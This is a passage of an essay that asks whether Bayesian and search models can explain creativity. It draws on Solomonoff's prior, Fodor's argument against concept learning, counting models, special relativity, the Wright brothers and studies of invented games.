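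The answer is a stronger objection to search models. Since the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm works with almost any way of proposing ideas, the Bayesian part of the model does little to predict which idea will come next. Random changes could supply the proposals, and so could Schulz's pendulum. Researchers have to find out separately how people make proposals, as Bramley and colleagues did with their game of coloured cones. Evidence that people weigh hypotheses as Bayes' rule requires doesn't show how they generate them. A mechanistic claim about creativity therefore needs evidence about how people generate hypotheses, which the descriptive claim doesn't need.

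Adding a generator may still not satisfy Deutsch, who thinks that humans and any artificial minds capable of thought must create knowledge in fundamentally the same way. He writes that nobody should be able to know in advance which ideas an artificial mind can never contemplate. Jern and Kemp's learner fails this test because it can invent plants of any height but cannot describe a plant by anything else.

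## Whether every possible idea is there from the start

A defender of the statistical account can answer Deutsch by giving learners a richer language than one that describes plants only by height. With a few basic concepts and some rules for combining them, a mind could express infinitely many hypotheses, each with its own prior. Updating can't add a hypothesis, but that would hardly matter, because every possible hypothesis would already exist and creativity would be a search for the good ones.

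### A prior for every program

A grammar can supply the priors. Suppose an egg with stripes and spots touches a stick made of segments, the stick's length changes, and a learner wants to know the rule. The learner writes a candidate rule by tossing a coin. On heads, the learner writes one of four items at random: the stick's old length, the number of stripes, the number of spots, or the number 2. On tails, the learner writes "plus", "minus" or "times" at random, and fills the gap on each side by repeating the whole procedure.

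Any single item then has a probability of 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8. The rule "stripes × length" has a probability of 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/8 × 1/8 = 1/384, and "(stripes × length) − spots" has a probability of 1/18,432, because each extra operation divides the probability by 48. So the grammar assigns priors to infinitely many rules, and gives shorter ones higher priors, without anyone setting them one at a time.

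This grammar can't express a rule such as "if there are more stripes than spots, double the length". Adding conditions and letting rules call themselves makes it more like a programming language. A language that can express every possible computation is called Turing-universal, and most programming languages are.

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff took this idea to its limit. Imagine feeding a universal computer a program made of random bits, chosen by tossing a coin. The chance of getting a particular program that is L bits long is 2^−L, which is about one in a thousand for 10 bits and one in a million for 20. Solomonoff's prior for some data x adds up these chances for all the programs that would produce it:

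M(x) = the sum, over all programs that output x, of 2^−(length of the program in bits)

No program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the total from exceeding 1. This prior covers every hypothesis that a computer could work out. Changing the programming language changes the prior by at most a constant factor, because a translator of fixed length can convert programs from one universal language to another.

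No computer can calculate this prior exactly, because it would have to know which programs eventually produce x, and Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. A computer can run more programs for longer and add up the successes, but nobody can tell how far the total still has to rise. The blind search that worried Schulz would also be far too slow. A hundred bits is about a dozen characters of ordinary computer text, and trying every 100-bit program at a million per second would take about 40 million billion years.

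### Fodor's argument that nobody learns a new concept

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that if learning means testing hypotheses, as this picture of the mind holds, then nobody ever learns a new concept. Rule and Piantadosi distinguish three versions of the argument in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (2025).

In 1975, Fodor argued that learners must be able to state a hypothesis before they can test it. If a new concept is a combination of old ones, the learner could already express it, and if it isn't, the learner can't state the hypothesis that would introduce it. Learning therefore can't increase what a mind can express, just as no program written in Python can make Python able to express something it couldn't before.

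In 1981, Fodor added an empirical claim. He had looked for definitions of everyday words in simpler terms, and almost all of them failed. Most concepts therefore seemed to have no parts, so people couldn't learn them by combining others, and they had to be innate, including, notoriously, the concept of a carburettor. Fodor admitted at the end, "I am not convinced myself."

By 2008 Fodor thought the empirical claim was unnecessary. To learn the concept "green or triangular", someone would have to test the hypothesis that it applies to things that are green or triangular, but anyone who can think that already has the concept. Deutsch starts from much the same premise about hypothesis testing but infers that something else must create new ideas. Fodor infers that the ideas were available all along, though he allowed that experience might trigger them in ways that don't count as learning.

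Some modellers have partly agreed with Fodor. In 2012 Ullman, Noah Goodman and Tenenbaum wrote that in one sense a learner must start with access to every law and concept needed for the final theory, but that in another sense the learner makes real discoveries.

Deigan (2021), in *Don't Trust Fodor's Guide in Monte Carlo*, thinks they conceded too much. Deigan accepts that learning a concept by testing hypotheses requires considering a hypothesis that contains it, but denies that considering the concept shows that the learner already had the ability to think it. A terrible golfer may hit a hole-in-one thanks to a tree and a gust of wind without having the ability to hit holes-in-one. Likewise, a child who knows about magnets may randomly alter a theory and, by luck, consider the concept of things that magnets attract but that don't attract each other. If the child's observations support the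 new theory and the child adopts it, the child can then think about such things at will, and has learned to do so by testing a hypothesis.

This reply works only for learners who come up with hypotheses at random. Rule and Piantadosi think it contains a more general point, that picking one hypothesis out of a vast number takes information, however the mind does it.

### What can be expressed and what someone has thought of

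Rule and Piantadosi illustrate this with imaginary word processors. All of them have a keyboard, so they can display any text, including *The Hobbit*, but they differ in how much the user has to contribute.

| Word processor | Information the user must supply to display *The Hobbit* |
|---|---|
| Keyboard only | about 587,000 bits |
| Keyboard and an unlabelled button for each sentence | about 36,316 bits |
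| Keyboard and an unlabelled button for each chapter | about 57 bits |
| Keyboard and one button for the whole book | almost none |

The 57 bits are what it takes to press 19 chapter buttons in the right order, since there are 19 × 18 × … × 1 possible orders. Rule and Piantadosi propose measuring how far a mind possesses a concept in the same way:

degree of possession = (total information in the concept) − (information the learner must still take in to represent it)

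By this measure, the word processor with sentence buttons possesses about 94% of *The Hobbit*. Possession is then a matter of degree, and learning can increase it without increasing what the mind could in principle express. Rule and Piantadosi think human minds are Turing-universal and so have no expressive power left to gain. On that view, Fodor was right that learning can't add expressive power, but this has little bearing on whether people learn concepts.

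Their argument also weakens the defender's reply. If a universal language already contains every idea, it does so in the way a keyboard contains every book. A keyboard can produce *The Hobbit*, but that doesn't explain how Tolkien came to write it. An explanation of creativity has to identify where the rest of the information came from, which means showing why a person's prior and search methods made one idea reachable and another not.

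Limited memory makes the distinction matter more. Rule and Piantadosi describe a mind that can combine at most five symbols at a time, so it can't express an idea that needs six. But if it stores two groups of three symbols under new names, it can express the idea by combining the two names. Fodor set such limits aside as theoretically uninteresting, but every actual mind has them, so learning does make new thoughts possible.

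Children's counting shows how this might work. Children learn to recite "one, two, three" up to six or more before they know what the words mean. They then learn the meanings of the first three or four one by one over about a year. A child who knows only "one" and "two" will hand over two toys when asked for two, but grab a handful when asked for three. At about three and a half, children suddenly understand all the number words they can recite.

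Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2012), in *Bootstrapping in a language of thought*, modelled this leap as Bayesian inference over small programs that take a set of objects and return a number word. The programs are built from operations such as checking whether a set has one, two or three members, removing a member, moving to the next word in the list, and letting a program call itself. One program checks for sets of one, two and three and has no answer for anything larger. Another counts sets of any size by returning "one" for a single object and otherwise removing an object, counting the rest, and moving to the next word.

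A made-up example shows why the change would be sudden. Suppose that the counting program is 10 bits longer, so it starts out 1,024 times less probable. Suppose also that the first program can only guess among ten number words for larger sets. Each correctly named larger set multiplies the odds in favour of the counting program by ten. After three such examples the two programs are about equally probable, and after five the counting program is nearly 100 times as probable.

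The real model passes through the same stages as children before making the leap. It also addresses a criticism by the psychologist Lance Rips and colleagues, that a child's first few number words also fit a system in which counting starts again after ten, so that "eleven" means one. The model can express this system and will learn it if the evidence favours it. Otherwise it favours ordinary counting, which needs a shorter program. Piantadosi and colleagues describe the model as at least an existence proof. It shows that statistical inference could produce the leap, but they chose the building blocks, including the ability of a program to call itself.

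Susan Carey, whose theory of counting inspired the model, holds that learning can create new basic concepts that a child's earlier ones can't define. The philosopher Georges Rey objects that such a child had the concept all along and only began to use it. Carey (2014) replies that if "having" a concept means only that one could develop it, then the claim that people have all their concepts at birth is "unproblematic, but empty". This seems right, and it also applies to a defender of the model who claims that the statistical learner had every idea from the start.

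Psychologists at the University of Edinburgh used the puzzle of the egg and the stick to test the difference between expressing an idea and thinking of it. The correct rule was "(stripes × length) − spots". In their first two experiments, some people saw three examples that showed what the stripes did, then three in which the spots mattered too. Others saw the same sets in the opposite order. Everyone could look back at all six examples, but 38% of the first group stated the correct rule at the end, compared with 6% of the second. Most people in the second group had started with a complicated rule, and about half of these kept it or made it more complicated.

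The toy grammar illustrates a possible explanation. Suppose a learner who has discovered "stripes × length" stores it as a fifth item. Writing down any given item now has a probability of 1/2 × 1/5 = 1/10. The learner can then reach the full rule by subtracting spots from the stored item, which has a probability of 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/600. That is about 30 times the original 1/18,432, although the language can express exactly the same rules as before. In the Edinburgh experiments, a model that stored and reused parts in this way reproduced the effect of order, while a similar model without storage didn't.

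In two further experiments, the order of the examples should have led people who reused parts to a rival rule, "stripes × (length − spots)", which fitted the same examples. Only five people found it, and more still gave the usual rule. So storage explains part of the result, but people also seem to expect effects to add up. In the melody-learning model of Zhou and colleagues, what someone learns first likewise affects what they are likely to think of later, because learned pieces are stored.

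### Changing the rules as a search one level up

Finding a longer rule in a fixed language looks like what Boden calls exploration. Wiggins (2006), in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, argues that transformational creativity is also exploration, of a space in which each point is a set of rules.

Wiggins first separates three things that Boden treated as one. The rules of a domain determine what belongs to it, a person's technique determines what they can find, and standards determine which finds are valuable. An expert organist and a struggling student may accept the same rules for harmonising a tune in Bach's style, but the organist's technique reaches harmonies that the student's doesn't. A person can change the rules by searching through possible rules as they would search through harmonies, but with a different technique and different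 standards. A new set of rules is good if it allows something valuable by the original standards. When August Kekulé proposed that the carbon atoms in benzene form a ring, he broke the rule that they form chains, but chemists judged the idea as they had judged earlier ones, by whether it explained their data.

In terms of probability, the two levels collapse into one:

P(idea) = the sum, over all sets of rules, of P(rules) × P(idea | rules)

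Suppose a chemist gives a probability of 0.99 to rules that allow only chains and 0.01 to rules under which a fifth of structures contain rings. Rings then have an overall probability of 0.002. If the chemist adopts the second set of rules, that probability rises to 0.2. To anyone who considers only the old rules, rings will seem to have gone from impossible to common, but the chemist, who considered both sets, gave them some probability throughout.

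This shows that one can describe transformation as search, provided that somebody has defined the space of rules. Wiggins meets this condition by assuming a universe that contains all possible concepts. Searching through rules also requires rules, and Wiggins leaves open what happens if one adds further levels. A bigger space is also not necessarily a more creative one. In the 1970s and 1980s, Douglas Lenat wrote programs that searched for mathematical concepts, and one of them, EURISKO, could also search for new rules of thumb to guide its search. According to *Improbable Creativity* (Dorin and Korb, 2009), Lenat's programs found some interesting things early on, such as a definition of number in terms of sets, but their results soon became trivial.

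Wiggins adds that a creator who transforms rules must in some sense be aware of them. If someone breaks a rule by accident and likes the result, Wiggins calls it serendipity. The awareness condition may be too strict, because a random change to the rules followed by a good test could have the same effect. But it distinguishes Kekulé from someone who draws a ring by mistake.

Dorin and Korb define creativity in terms of probability. For them, a framework is any procedure that produces things partly at random, such as a style of painting or the process of evolution. Creativity is introducing and using a framework that is fairly likely to produce patterns that existing frameworks would produce rarely or never. Negative numbers are an example, since no amount of work with positive whole numbers would have produced them. The less likely the patterns were before, the more creative the new framework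 is. A framework is no less creative if a random process discovered it.

The definition turns Boden's rather vague idea of the formerly impossible into a ratio of probabilities. But Dorin and Korb deliberately leave out value, which has odd consequences. A machine that only prints one particular string of a thousand random letters counts as highly creative, because it makes a hugely improbable pattern certain. They defend the omission by pointing out that Van Gogh and Copernicus were creative before people appreciated them. This shows that a work can be creative before anyone recognises its value, but its creativity could still depend on its having that value.

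### What special relativity recombined and what it changed

Einstein's special theory of relativity, published in 1905, is a good test of both accounts, because most of its ingredients already existed. The principle that the laws of motion are the same for everyone moving at a steady speed goes back to Galileo. James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism gave light a fixed speed. Henri Poincaré had discussed synchronising distant clocks with light signals, and Hendrik Lorentz had published the theory's central equations in 1904.

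The ingredients seemed to conflict. On the old view, if one observer records an event at position x and time t, an observer moving past at speed v records it at

x′ = x − vt and t′ = t

so someone chasing a beam of light should find it moving away at less than c. Einstein kept both Galileo's principle and the fixed speed of light, and gave up t′ = t, the assumption that everyone shares the same time. The equations become

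x′ = γ(x − vt) and t′ = γ(t − vx/c²), where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

Suppose two lamps 300 metres apart flash at the same moment according to clocks on the ground. A traveller moving from one lamp towards the other at 60% of the speed of light will find that the lamp ahead flashed 0.75 millionths of a second before the lamp behind. Lorentz had used almost the same formula for the traveller's time, t′, but he treated it as a mathematical device and still believed in one true time. So the equations and both principles were old, but Einstein changed the meaning of "at the same time".

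Wiggins's account fits this case well. Einstein removed a rule from physics, and physicists could judge the result by the usual standards of consistency and agreement with experiment. He was also aware of the rule, since he began his main argument by defining what it means for distant events to happen at the same time.

Under Dorin and Korb's definition, how creative Einstein's framework was depends on what one counts as the pattern. If the pattern is the equations, the framework was not very creative, because Lorentz's had already produced them. If it is the claim that no observer's time is the true one, the framework was highly creative, because neither Newton's nor Lorentz's physics would have produced that claim. Dorin and Korb accept that creativity is relative to the frameworks one compares, but here the comparison largely determines the answer.

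The defender has a stronger argument. In 1910 Vladimir Ignatowski showed that Galileo's principle, together with simple assumptions about space and time, leads to a family of equations like Einstein's, but with an unknown constant K in place of 1/c². Setting K to zero gives the old equations. A learner who started with this family could discover relativity by measuring K, which would be routine statistical inference. But Ignatowski published his result five years after Einstein published relativity. Physicists had to discover the family of equations too, and it is much easier to construct for someone who already knows relativity.

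A grammar over equations would also have contained relativity in 1900, perhaps not very far down a list ordered by length, since Einstein's equations are only slightly longer than the old ones. People still found the idea hard. Rule and Piantadosi suggest that, because of a bias towards thinking in Newtonian terms, a person could need more information to learn the concept of relativity than it takes to specify it.

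Some proposals try to explain how people cross such a distance. Bramley, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Local Search and the Evolution of World Models*, argue that people can only improve their overall picture of the world in small steps, by randomly changing and recombining parts of the one they have. Whether Einstein's step was small depends on the language it is expressed in, because deleting t′ = t barely changes the equations but greatly changes the concept of time. De Benedetto and Poth (2024), in *Bootstrapping Concepts via Hybridization*, propose that children's learning and conceptual change in science both involve repeatedly blending representations from different domains. Relativity fits this loosely, since it came from reconciling mechanics with electromagnetism. Neither proposal explains why Einstein questioned time when Lorentz, who had the equations, didn't.

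### The uses of a screwdriver

All these replies assume that there is a definite space of possibilities. The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman and the computer scientist Andrea Roli deny that this is always so. A screwdriver can turn a screw, but it can also open a tin of paint, wedge a door or, tied to a stick, spear a fish. Kauffman and Roli argue that the number of uses is indefinite, that the uses have no natural order, and that no procedure could list them all. Without a list, they argue, nobody can specify the set of possible outcomes or define probabilities over it. If they are right, nobody can build a Bayesian model of inventing new uses.

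The fact that possibilities can't all be listed doesn't by itself show that they can't have probabilities. Georg Cantor proved that even an endless list can't contain every point on a line, so it can't contain every height between 10 and 30 cm either. Yet a bell curve gives a probability to every range of heights, and a learner can sample a new plant's height from it. Similarly, Deigan points out that a learner who samples theories constructs each one when it is needed, rather than choosing from a complete set already in the mind. People also produce new sentences and legal chess moves without having represented them beforehand.

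Kauffman and Roli's argument is better understood as a claim that the set of uses has no definition. Even then, a sampler could cover every use that someone can describe in English, because each description is a finite string of letters. In principle, anyone could list all such strings, shortest first, and give each a probability. Most would be gibberish or useless advice, and no rule could pick out in advance the ones that describe a use that works. But an inventor doesn't need such a rule to propose a use, only a way to test it afterwards.

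However, the meaning of a description depends on the world. In 1850, random letters could have spelled out "use it as a phone stand", but nobody could have understood the suggestion or tried it. A modeller could have given the string a probability, but that would not have been a sensible estimate of how likely people were to have the idea. Kauffman and Roli therefore identify a real limit on the descriptive claim, because no model can predict how often people will have ideas that depend on things that don't yet exist. This limit doesn't affect the mechanistic claim, since a person can try prising off a stuck lid with a screwdriver without knowing what else a screwdriver might one day be good for.

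## Probability, value and the choice of problem

A search through every idea that English can describe would find far more gibberish than good advice. Search models separate the two with a measure of utility that the researchers choose, such as how much fun a game would be. Probability cannot replace this measure, because creative ideas are not simply the most probable ones or the least probable ones.

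### Why the best idea is seldom the most probable

The most probable idea is usually dull. Someone who invented plants by Jern and Kemp's method would tend to come up with a species about 20 cm tall, the same height as a known one.

Popper made a similar point about scientific theories, using a weather forecast as an example. If the chance of rain on Friday is 0.3, the chance of a fine Saturday is 0.6, and the two are independent, the chance of both is 0.18. Forecasting both gives more information than forecasting only one, but is less likely to be right. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, Popper concluded that the more a theory implies, the less probable it is. Scientists want theories that imply a lot, because these allow more predictions and therefore more tests. If they wanted only probability, the best forecast would be that it will either rain or not,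 since that is certain to be right.

Bayesians can accept most of this. Bayes' rule raises the probability of a hypothesis more when its successful predictions were precise, which is why the child learning "fep" came to prefer the narrow meaning. But no evidence can make rain on Friday followed by a fine Saturday more probable than rain on Friday. So when scientists prefer the bolder of two such claims, they must want something besides probability.

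The probability that an idea is true is different from the probability that anyone will think of it. Popper's argument concerns the first, and Simonton's measure of how readily an idea comes to mind concerns the second. A correct proof of a theorem is certain to be true, even if hardly anyone was likely to find it. A Cobb salad is neither true nor false, so we can only ask how likely somebody was to think of it.

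Improbability isn't enough to make something creative either. In *Creativity as Potentially Valuable Improbable Constructions*, Fedyk and Xu (2020) compare two pages of the same length. One contains an unexpected solution to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was unproved when they wrote. The other is covered in random words and numbers. Both are new in the sense that nobody has either in memory, and a monkey at a typewriter would be equally likely to type either one, but only the first is creative. Dorin and Korb leave value out of their definition of creativity, so they can't use it to distinguish the two pages.

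### Improbable ideas that might be valuable

Fedyk and Xu want one theory of creativity that covers both a four-year-old and a concert pianist, so they deny that the mind recognises creative ideas by checking whether they are new. Judging that an idea is unlike others requires a large stock of ideas to compare it with, which young children lack even though they are clearly creative. A child could more easily check whether exactly the same idea was already in memory, but then almost anything from a random idea generator would pass. Fedyk and Xu argue similarly against using originality or usefulness as the test.

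This argument does little to weaken the standard definition of creativity, because a creator can make something new and valuable without noticing that it is either. Debbie Brill's high jump technique, for example, was new to her whether or not she noticed. The argument is stronger against theories in which people find creative ideas by looking for novelty.

Fedyk and Xu propose instead that a mental process is creative when it "constructs potentially valuable improbable mental representations". It works in three steps.

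1. Constructive thinking supplies ideas. People combine what they already know, draw analogies, imagine how things might have been, play with words and imitate one another imperfectly.
2. Bayesian reasoning estimates how probable each idea is, given what the person already believes. The most probable ideas tend to become beliefs. The improbable ones can still be useful, because an idea that fits badly with someone's beliefs may show that some of those beliefs need to change.
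3. The person forecasts whether an improbable idea might be valuable, and keeps it in mind if so.

Fedyk and Xu also suggest that some ideas begin as noise. A computer that only follows rules can't produce true randomness, so engineers have to get it from a physical process. In the 1950s the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, used an "electronic roulette wheel" that counted irregular pulses to produce a book of a million random digits. Fedyk and Xu suggest that the brain might likewise convert random activity in the senses or the nervous system into raw material for thought, but they cite no experiment that shows this.

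On this theory, an idea can be valuable in two ways. It may help someone learn, as when a pupil suspects that a trusted teacher is wrong and goes to find out. Fedyk and Xu call this knowledge-seeking creativity. Or it may express skill that someone already has, which they call expertise-dependent creativity, as when a surgeon designs an operation that takes half the time. The two can reinforce each other, because experts learn how to learn. A biologist whose experiments have failed may get better at designing new ones.

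Fedyk and Xu, like Deutsch, hold that Bayesian reasoning only sorts ideas and adds no new information. They also argue that a learner who only updated the probabilities of existing hypotheses would eventually get stuck, because it would have no better ones to replace them. On their view, creativity helps to explain why Bayesian learning works, which is almost the reverse of the claim that Bayesian inference explains creativity.

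One weakness of the theory is that its second step depends on the probability that an idea is true. A suspicion about a teacher can have such a probability, but a performance of a Rachmaninov prelude, one of Fedyk and Xu's own examples, can't, because people don't believe or disbelieve a performance. Fedyk and Xu could say instead that few pianists would have played the prelude that way, but judging this requires comparing it with other performances, and they say young children can't make that sort of comparison.

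The third step is the vaguest. Fedyk and Xu suggest that people may forecast a new idea's value by remembering that taking new ideas seriously has been worthwhile in the past. But that memory would raise the forecast for every new idea equally, so it couldn't distinguish the proof from the random page. To tell them apart, people would need the kind of knowledge about uses that Fedyk and Xu say young children lack.

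They also don't explain what makes things valuable. On their account, an idea has value if it leads to something else valuable, such as learning, beauty or pleasure. They take the value of learning for granted and don't say how a person weighs it against the rest. Their test for expertise is more definite. A person is an expert when there is almost no gap between what the person can do and actually does. They call this sufficient for creativity, but an accountant who adds up a column of figures perfectly has also closed that gap, without necessarily being creative.

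The steps could also come in a different order. In *The Role of Value in Creative Imagining*, Langkau (2026) argues that value sometimes enters only when a person judges a finished idea, and sometimes guides the imagination from the start by directing attention. Einstein's thought experiment of chasing a beam of light is an example of judgment at the end. Langkau cites the philosopher Michael Stuart's observation that someone travelling at that speed would explode, and that human eyes couldn't see the light wave as the experiment requires. Einstein had to ignore this while imagining the scene, and could apply the standards of physics only to what he drew from it. Langkau also discusses the philosopher Berys Gaut's example of the chess champion Garry Kasparov, who considered far fewer moves than a computer but mostly good ones, which Gaut credits to experience and talent.

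If values guide what comes to mind, then the probability of an idea depends on who is thinking. An idea that is very unlikely to occur to most people may be quite likely to occur to someone who cares about the right things. A model that estimates probabilities only from the examples a person has seen would leave out this effect of values.

### Whether inventors believe against the evidence

Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, argue that probabilistic accounts get inventors' beliefs wrong. On these accounts, the strength of a belief should match the evidence for it. But an inventor often has to believe something before there is evidence for it, because otherwise nobody would do the work that produces the evidence. Felin and Holweg call this mismatch "data-belief asymmetry", and their main example is the Wright brothers.

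There was plenty of evidence against flying machines. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte pointed out that no flying bird weighed more than 50 pounds, and concluded that a machine carrying a person could never fly. The astronomer Simon Newcomb argued in 1901 that no combination of known materials would make human flight possible, and Lord Kelvin said he had "not the slightest molecule of faith" in it. The glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal had died in a crash in 1896. Samuel Langley's machine failed in 1903, a few weeks before the Wrights first flew, and the *New York Times* estimated that success would take one million to ten million years. Felin and Holweg conclude that "no rational Bayesian should have believed in heavier-than-air flight".

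The Wrights asked why earlier machines had failed. They watched how birds banked and turned, studied other people's records, and built a wind tunnel to measure lift. Their measurements showed that some of Lilienthal's figures were too high. Felin and Holweg think that the brothers' belief that flight was possible came first and guided which data they looked for.

Felin and Holweg rely on a letter in which Wilbur Wright described himself as "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible". They say he sent it to Langley in 1899, but he sent it in 1900 to Octave Chanute, an engineer who had experimented with gliders (Wright 1900, *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*). In the letter, Wilbur gave reasons for his belief. Buzzards soar without flapping, which suggested to him that people needed skill more than engines. He also wrote that Lilienthal had spent only about five hours in the air in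 five years, which was far too little practice to learn anything difficult. In a 1909 deposition quoted in Smithsonian Education's *The Flight Forebears*, Wilbur added that insects, fish, reptiles, birds and mammals with very different bodies were all flying every day.

The past failures were also weak evidence against flight. Suppose someone starts out thinking that human flight is as likely to be possible as impossible. If it is impossible, every attempt will fail. If it is possible but takes hours of practice that nobody has had, the chance that every attempt so far would fail might be 0.95. By Bayes' rule, the failures reduce the probability that flight is possible only from 0.5 to 0.49. LeConte and Wilbur drew different conclusions partly because Wilbur had thought of a hypothesis that made the failures likely. A rational Bayesian could have agreed with Wilbur, but Bayes' rule wouldn't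 have supplied the hypothesis.

Working on an idea also doesn't require believing that it will succeed. In his first letter to the Smithsonian Institution in 1899, which *Information, Please* reproduces, Wilbur Wright said he was convinced that people could fly, but hoped only to help "the future worker who will attain final success". The 1901 glider had too little lift, and he came home thinking the experiments had failed. According to *Not within a Thousand Years*, he predicted then that people would fly one day, but not in the brothers' lifetime. They carried on and solved much of the problem the following year.

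Felin and Holweg measure the strength of a belief by how likely a person is to act on it, an idea they take from the philosopher Frank Ramsey. But people also act on what they stand to gain. Someone who buys a lottery ticket doesn't believe that it will win. Ramsey measured belief by the odds at which someone would accept a bet, which takes the stakes into account.

Suppose an inventor thinks that a design has a 2% chance of working. Success would be worth £1,000,000 to her, and building the machine would cost £50,000. If she builds it straight away, the average result is

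0.02 × £1,000,000 − £50,000 = −£30,000

so she shouldn't. But suppose she can first test a small model for £2,000. A good design will always pass the test, and a bad one will pass 10% of the time. The chance of a pass is then

0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.118

If the model fails, she stops. If it passes, she builds the machine. She pays for the test every time, pays for the machine 11.8% of the time and wins the prize 2% of the time, so the average result is

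0.02 × £1,000,000 − 0.118 × £50,000 − £2,000 = £12,100

The test is worth doing even though she is 98% sure that the design is bad. If the model passes, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the design works to 0.02 ÷ 0.118, or about 17%. She should then build the machine, although she still expects it to fail. All her beliefs match the evidence, though an observer may think she is stubbornly ignoring it.

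This answers much of Felin and Holweg's argument, since a small probability multiplied by a large value can justify years of work, and a test can be worth running for the data it will produce. They may still be right about psychology, because people who calculated that they would probably fail might give up sooner than people who were sure of success, and Wilbur did call his belief a disease. The Wrights' example can't settle this, since Felin and Holweg admit that they picked a case in which the unpopular belief proved correct. Other inventors were just as determined to build machines that could never have worked.

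The calculation also doesn't explain how the inventor thought of the design, or why success is worth £1,000,000 to her. Someone who didn't care about flying would value success at zero, and then no probability of success would justify the test.

### Goals that people make up

Some goals look pointless because they serve no obvious need, such as food, money or company. Gareth Wild, for example, set out to park in every space at a particular supermarket. *In praise of folly* (Chu, Tenenbaum and Schulz, 2024) argues that such goals can be valuable even when they are foolish or impossible, because a goal contains information that helps people think and plan. Anyone who adopted Wild's goal would have to decide which spaces counted, keep a record, and work out when the popular ones were likely to be free. Other people can use the plans and ideas developed for a goal without sharing the reason for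 pursuing it.

This extends Schulz's argument that people use the form of a question to narrow their search for an answer. A goal also narrows the search, and it provides a standard for judging the results. Chu (2023), in *Goals, Play, and Cognitive Pragmatism*, also concludes that people treat goals as useful constraints on reasoning. So the value term in a model of invention may also help explain which ideas come to mind, though it still doesn't explain why Wild chose parking spaces.

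In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (2024), Davidson, Todd and colleagues studied how people make up goals by asking them to invent games. Participants explored a simulated child's bedroom full of balls, blocks and other objects, then described a single-player game with a way of keeping score, which they could play and revise. After removing duplicates, unclear entries and games that broke the rules, the researchers had 98 games.

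Davidson and colleagues translated each game by hand into a small program that specifies what the player must do, how many points it earns, and sometimes how to set up the room or when the game ends. For a simple game, the program might count each time the player throws a ball into the bin. A computer can run the program on a record of what a player did to work out the score. They call a goal written this way a reward-producing program because it turns behaviour into a measure of success.

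The programs showed that people often reuse parts. Ignoring which objects were involved, the researchers found 126 structures, and the five most common made up 47.5% of all the uses. But 63 of the structures appeared only once, so there were also many unusual ideas. People also relied on common sense about physics. They threw balls and stacked blocks, and a few threw blocks, but nobody proposed stacking balls.

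Davidson and colleagues then built a model that invents games through the two stages of proposal and evaluation. To evaluate a game, the model scores its program on 89 features, such as its size, whether any part is redundant, and whether the actions it requires seem feasible. The researchers set the weights of these features by damaging the human games at random and adjusting the weights until the originals scored higher than the damaged copies. The resulting score, called fitness, roughly measures how much a game resembles the ones people made.

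To propose games, the model keeps a collection sorted into niches, so that throwing games don't compete with stacking games. It picks a game from the collection, changes it at random or recombines it with another, and scores the result. The new game enters the collection if its niche is empty or it scores higher than the game already there. This produced 2,000 games, half of which scored higher than the typical human game. Drawing programs at random from the grammar gave much worse results, so a space of possible goals was not enough without a way to judge them.

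A hundred people then rated three kinds of game without knowing the source of each: human games, model games from niches that also contained a human game, and model games from niches that no participant's game had occupied. The table shows how much higher the human games scored on a five-point scale, after allowing for differences between raters and between individual games.

| Rating | Human games minus model games in the same niches | Human games minus model games in new niches |
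|---|---|---|
| Easy to understand | 0.00 | 1.04 |
| Fun to play | 0.14 | 1.02 |
| Human-like | 0.20 | 1.40 |
| Creative | 0.23 | 0.49 |

None of the differences in the middle column was statistically significant, and a separate comparison suggested that the model wasn't just copying human games. But the standard errors were around 0.3 and the raters often disagreed, so the study could have missed a modest difference. In the new niches, the model's games were clearly harder to understand, less fun and less human-like. Many combined sensible parts that didn't belong together, such as throwing golf balls and placing blocks.

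Games with higher fitness scores tended to be rated as more fun, easier to understand and more human-like, but less creative. Davidson and colleagues think the score favours the games most typical of the collection. This is some direct evidence that the most probable idea isn't the most creative one, although people often still expected to enjoy it. Collins and colleagues' model of board games would also favour typical games that are fun.

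The study shows that we can model goals like other ideas, as things people build from familiar parts and then judge. It explains much less about why people want to pursue them. The researchers asked participants to invent a game, so participants didn't have to decide whether to invent one, and the model learned its standards from the games they made. Davidson and colleagues point out that they left out motives such as curiosity and the wish to learn, and that they don't know how to write an abstract goal like doing well in school as a program.

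Any model that evaluated goals by such motives would need a source for the motives. If people chose them by some further standard, that standard would need a source too. The regress could stop at wants that nobody chose, such as curiosity or the enjoyment of a challenge, which may come from evolution and upbringing. A person could then invent any number of new goals without choosing the wants behind them.

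### Deutsch on choosing motives

In The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch says that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations" rather than mechanically turning them into actions. He compares this to science, in which people see a problem, guess at explanations, and then criticise and test them.

The inventor's calculation clearly illustrates what Deutsch means by turning motivations into actions. She starts with something she wants and calculates whether to pay for the test. If Deutsch is right, a theory that explains only this kind of calculation leaves out the main part of thinking, however well it handles the probabilities.

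A defender of the statistical account could ask how anyone chooses a motivation. If people choose it because it serves something else they want, they are calculating again, and if they choose it for no reason, the choice is random. Deutsch could answer that people need no supreme aim to judge their other aims by, because they can criticise aims as they criticise theories, by finding that one conflicts with others or rests on a mistake. That seems a fair description of how people change their minds about what they want, but like Deutsch's account of new ideas, it lacks a mechanism.

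Popper, whom Deutsch follows, partly explained where new problems come from. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he described the growth of knowledge as a cycle in which people meet a problem, propose a tentative theory, and remove its errors, which leads them to new problems. The Wrights' work fits this cycle well. The 1901 glider's poor lift led them to suspect that the published lift figures were wrong, and measuring lift became a problem in its own right. Wilbur's aims also grew. In 1899 he hoped to contribute something to a later inventor's success, and four years later the brothers were flying their own machine.

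A search model with fixed utilities could not easily account for such changes. A modeller could add a process that revises the utilities, but would then have to explain what guides it.

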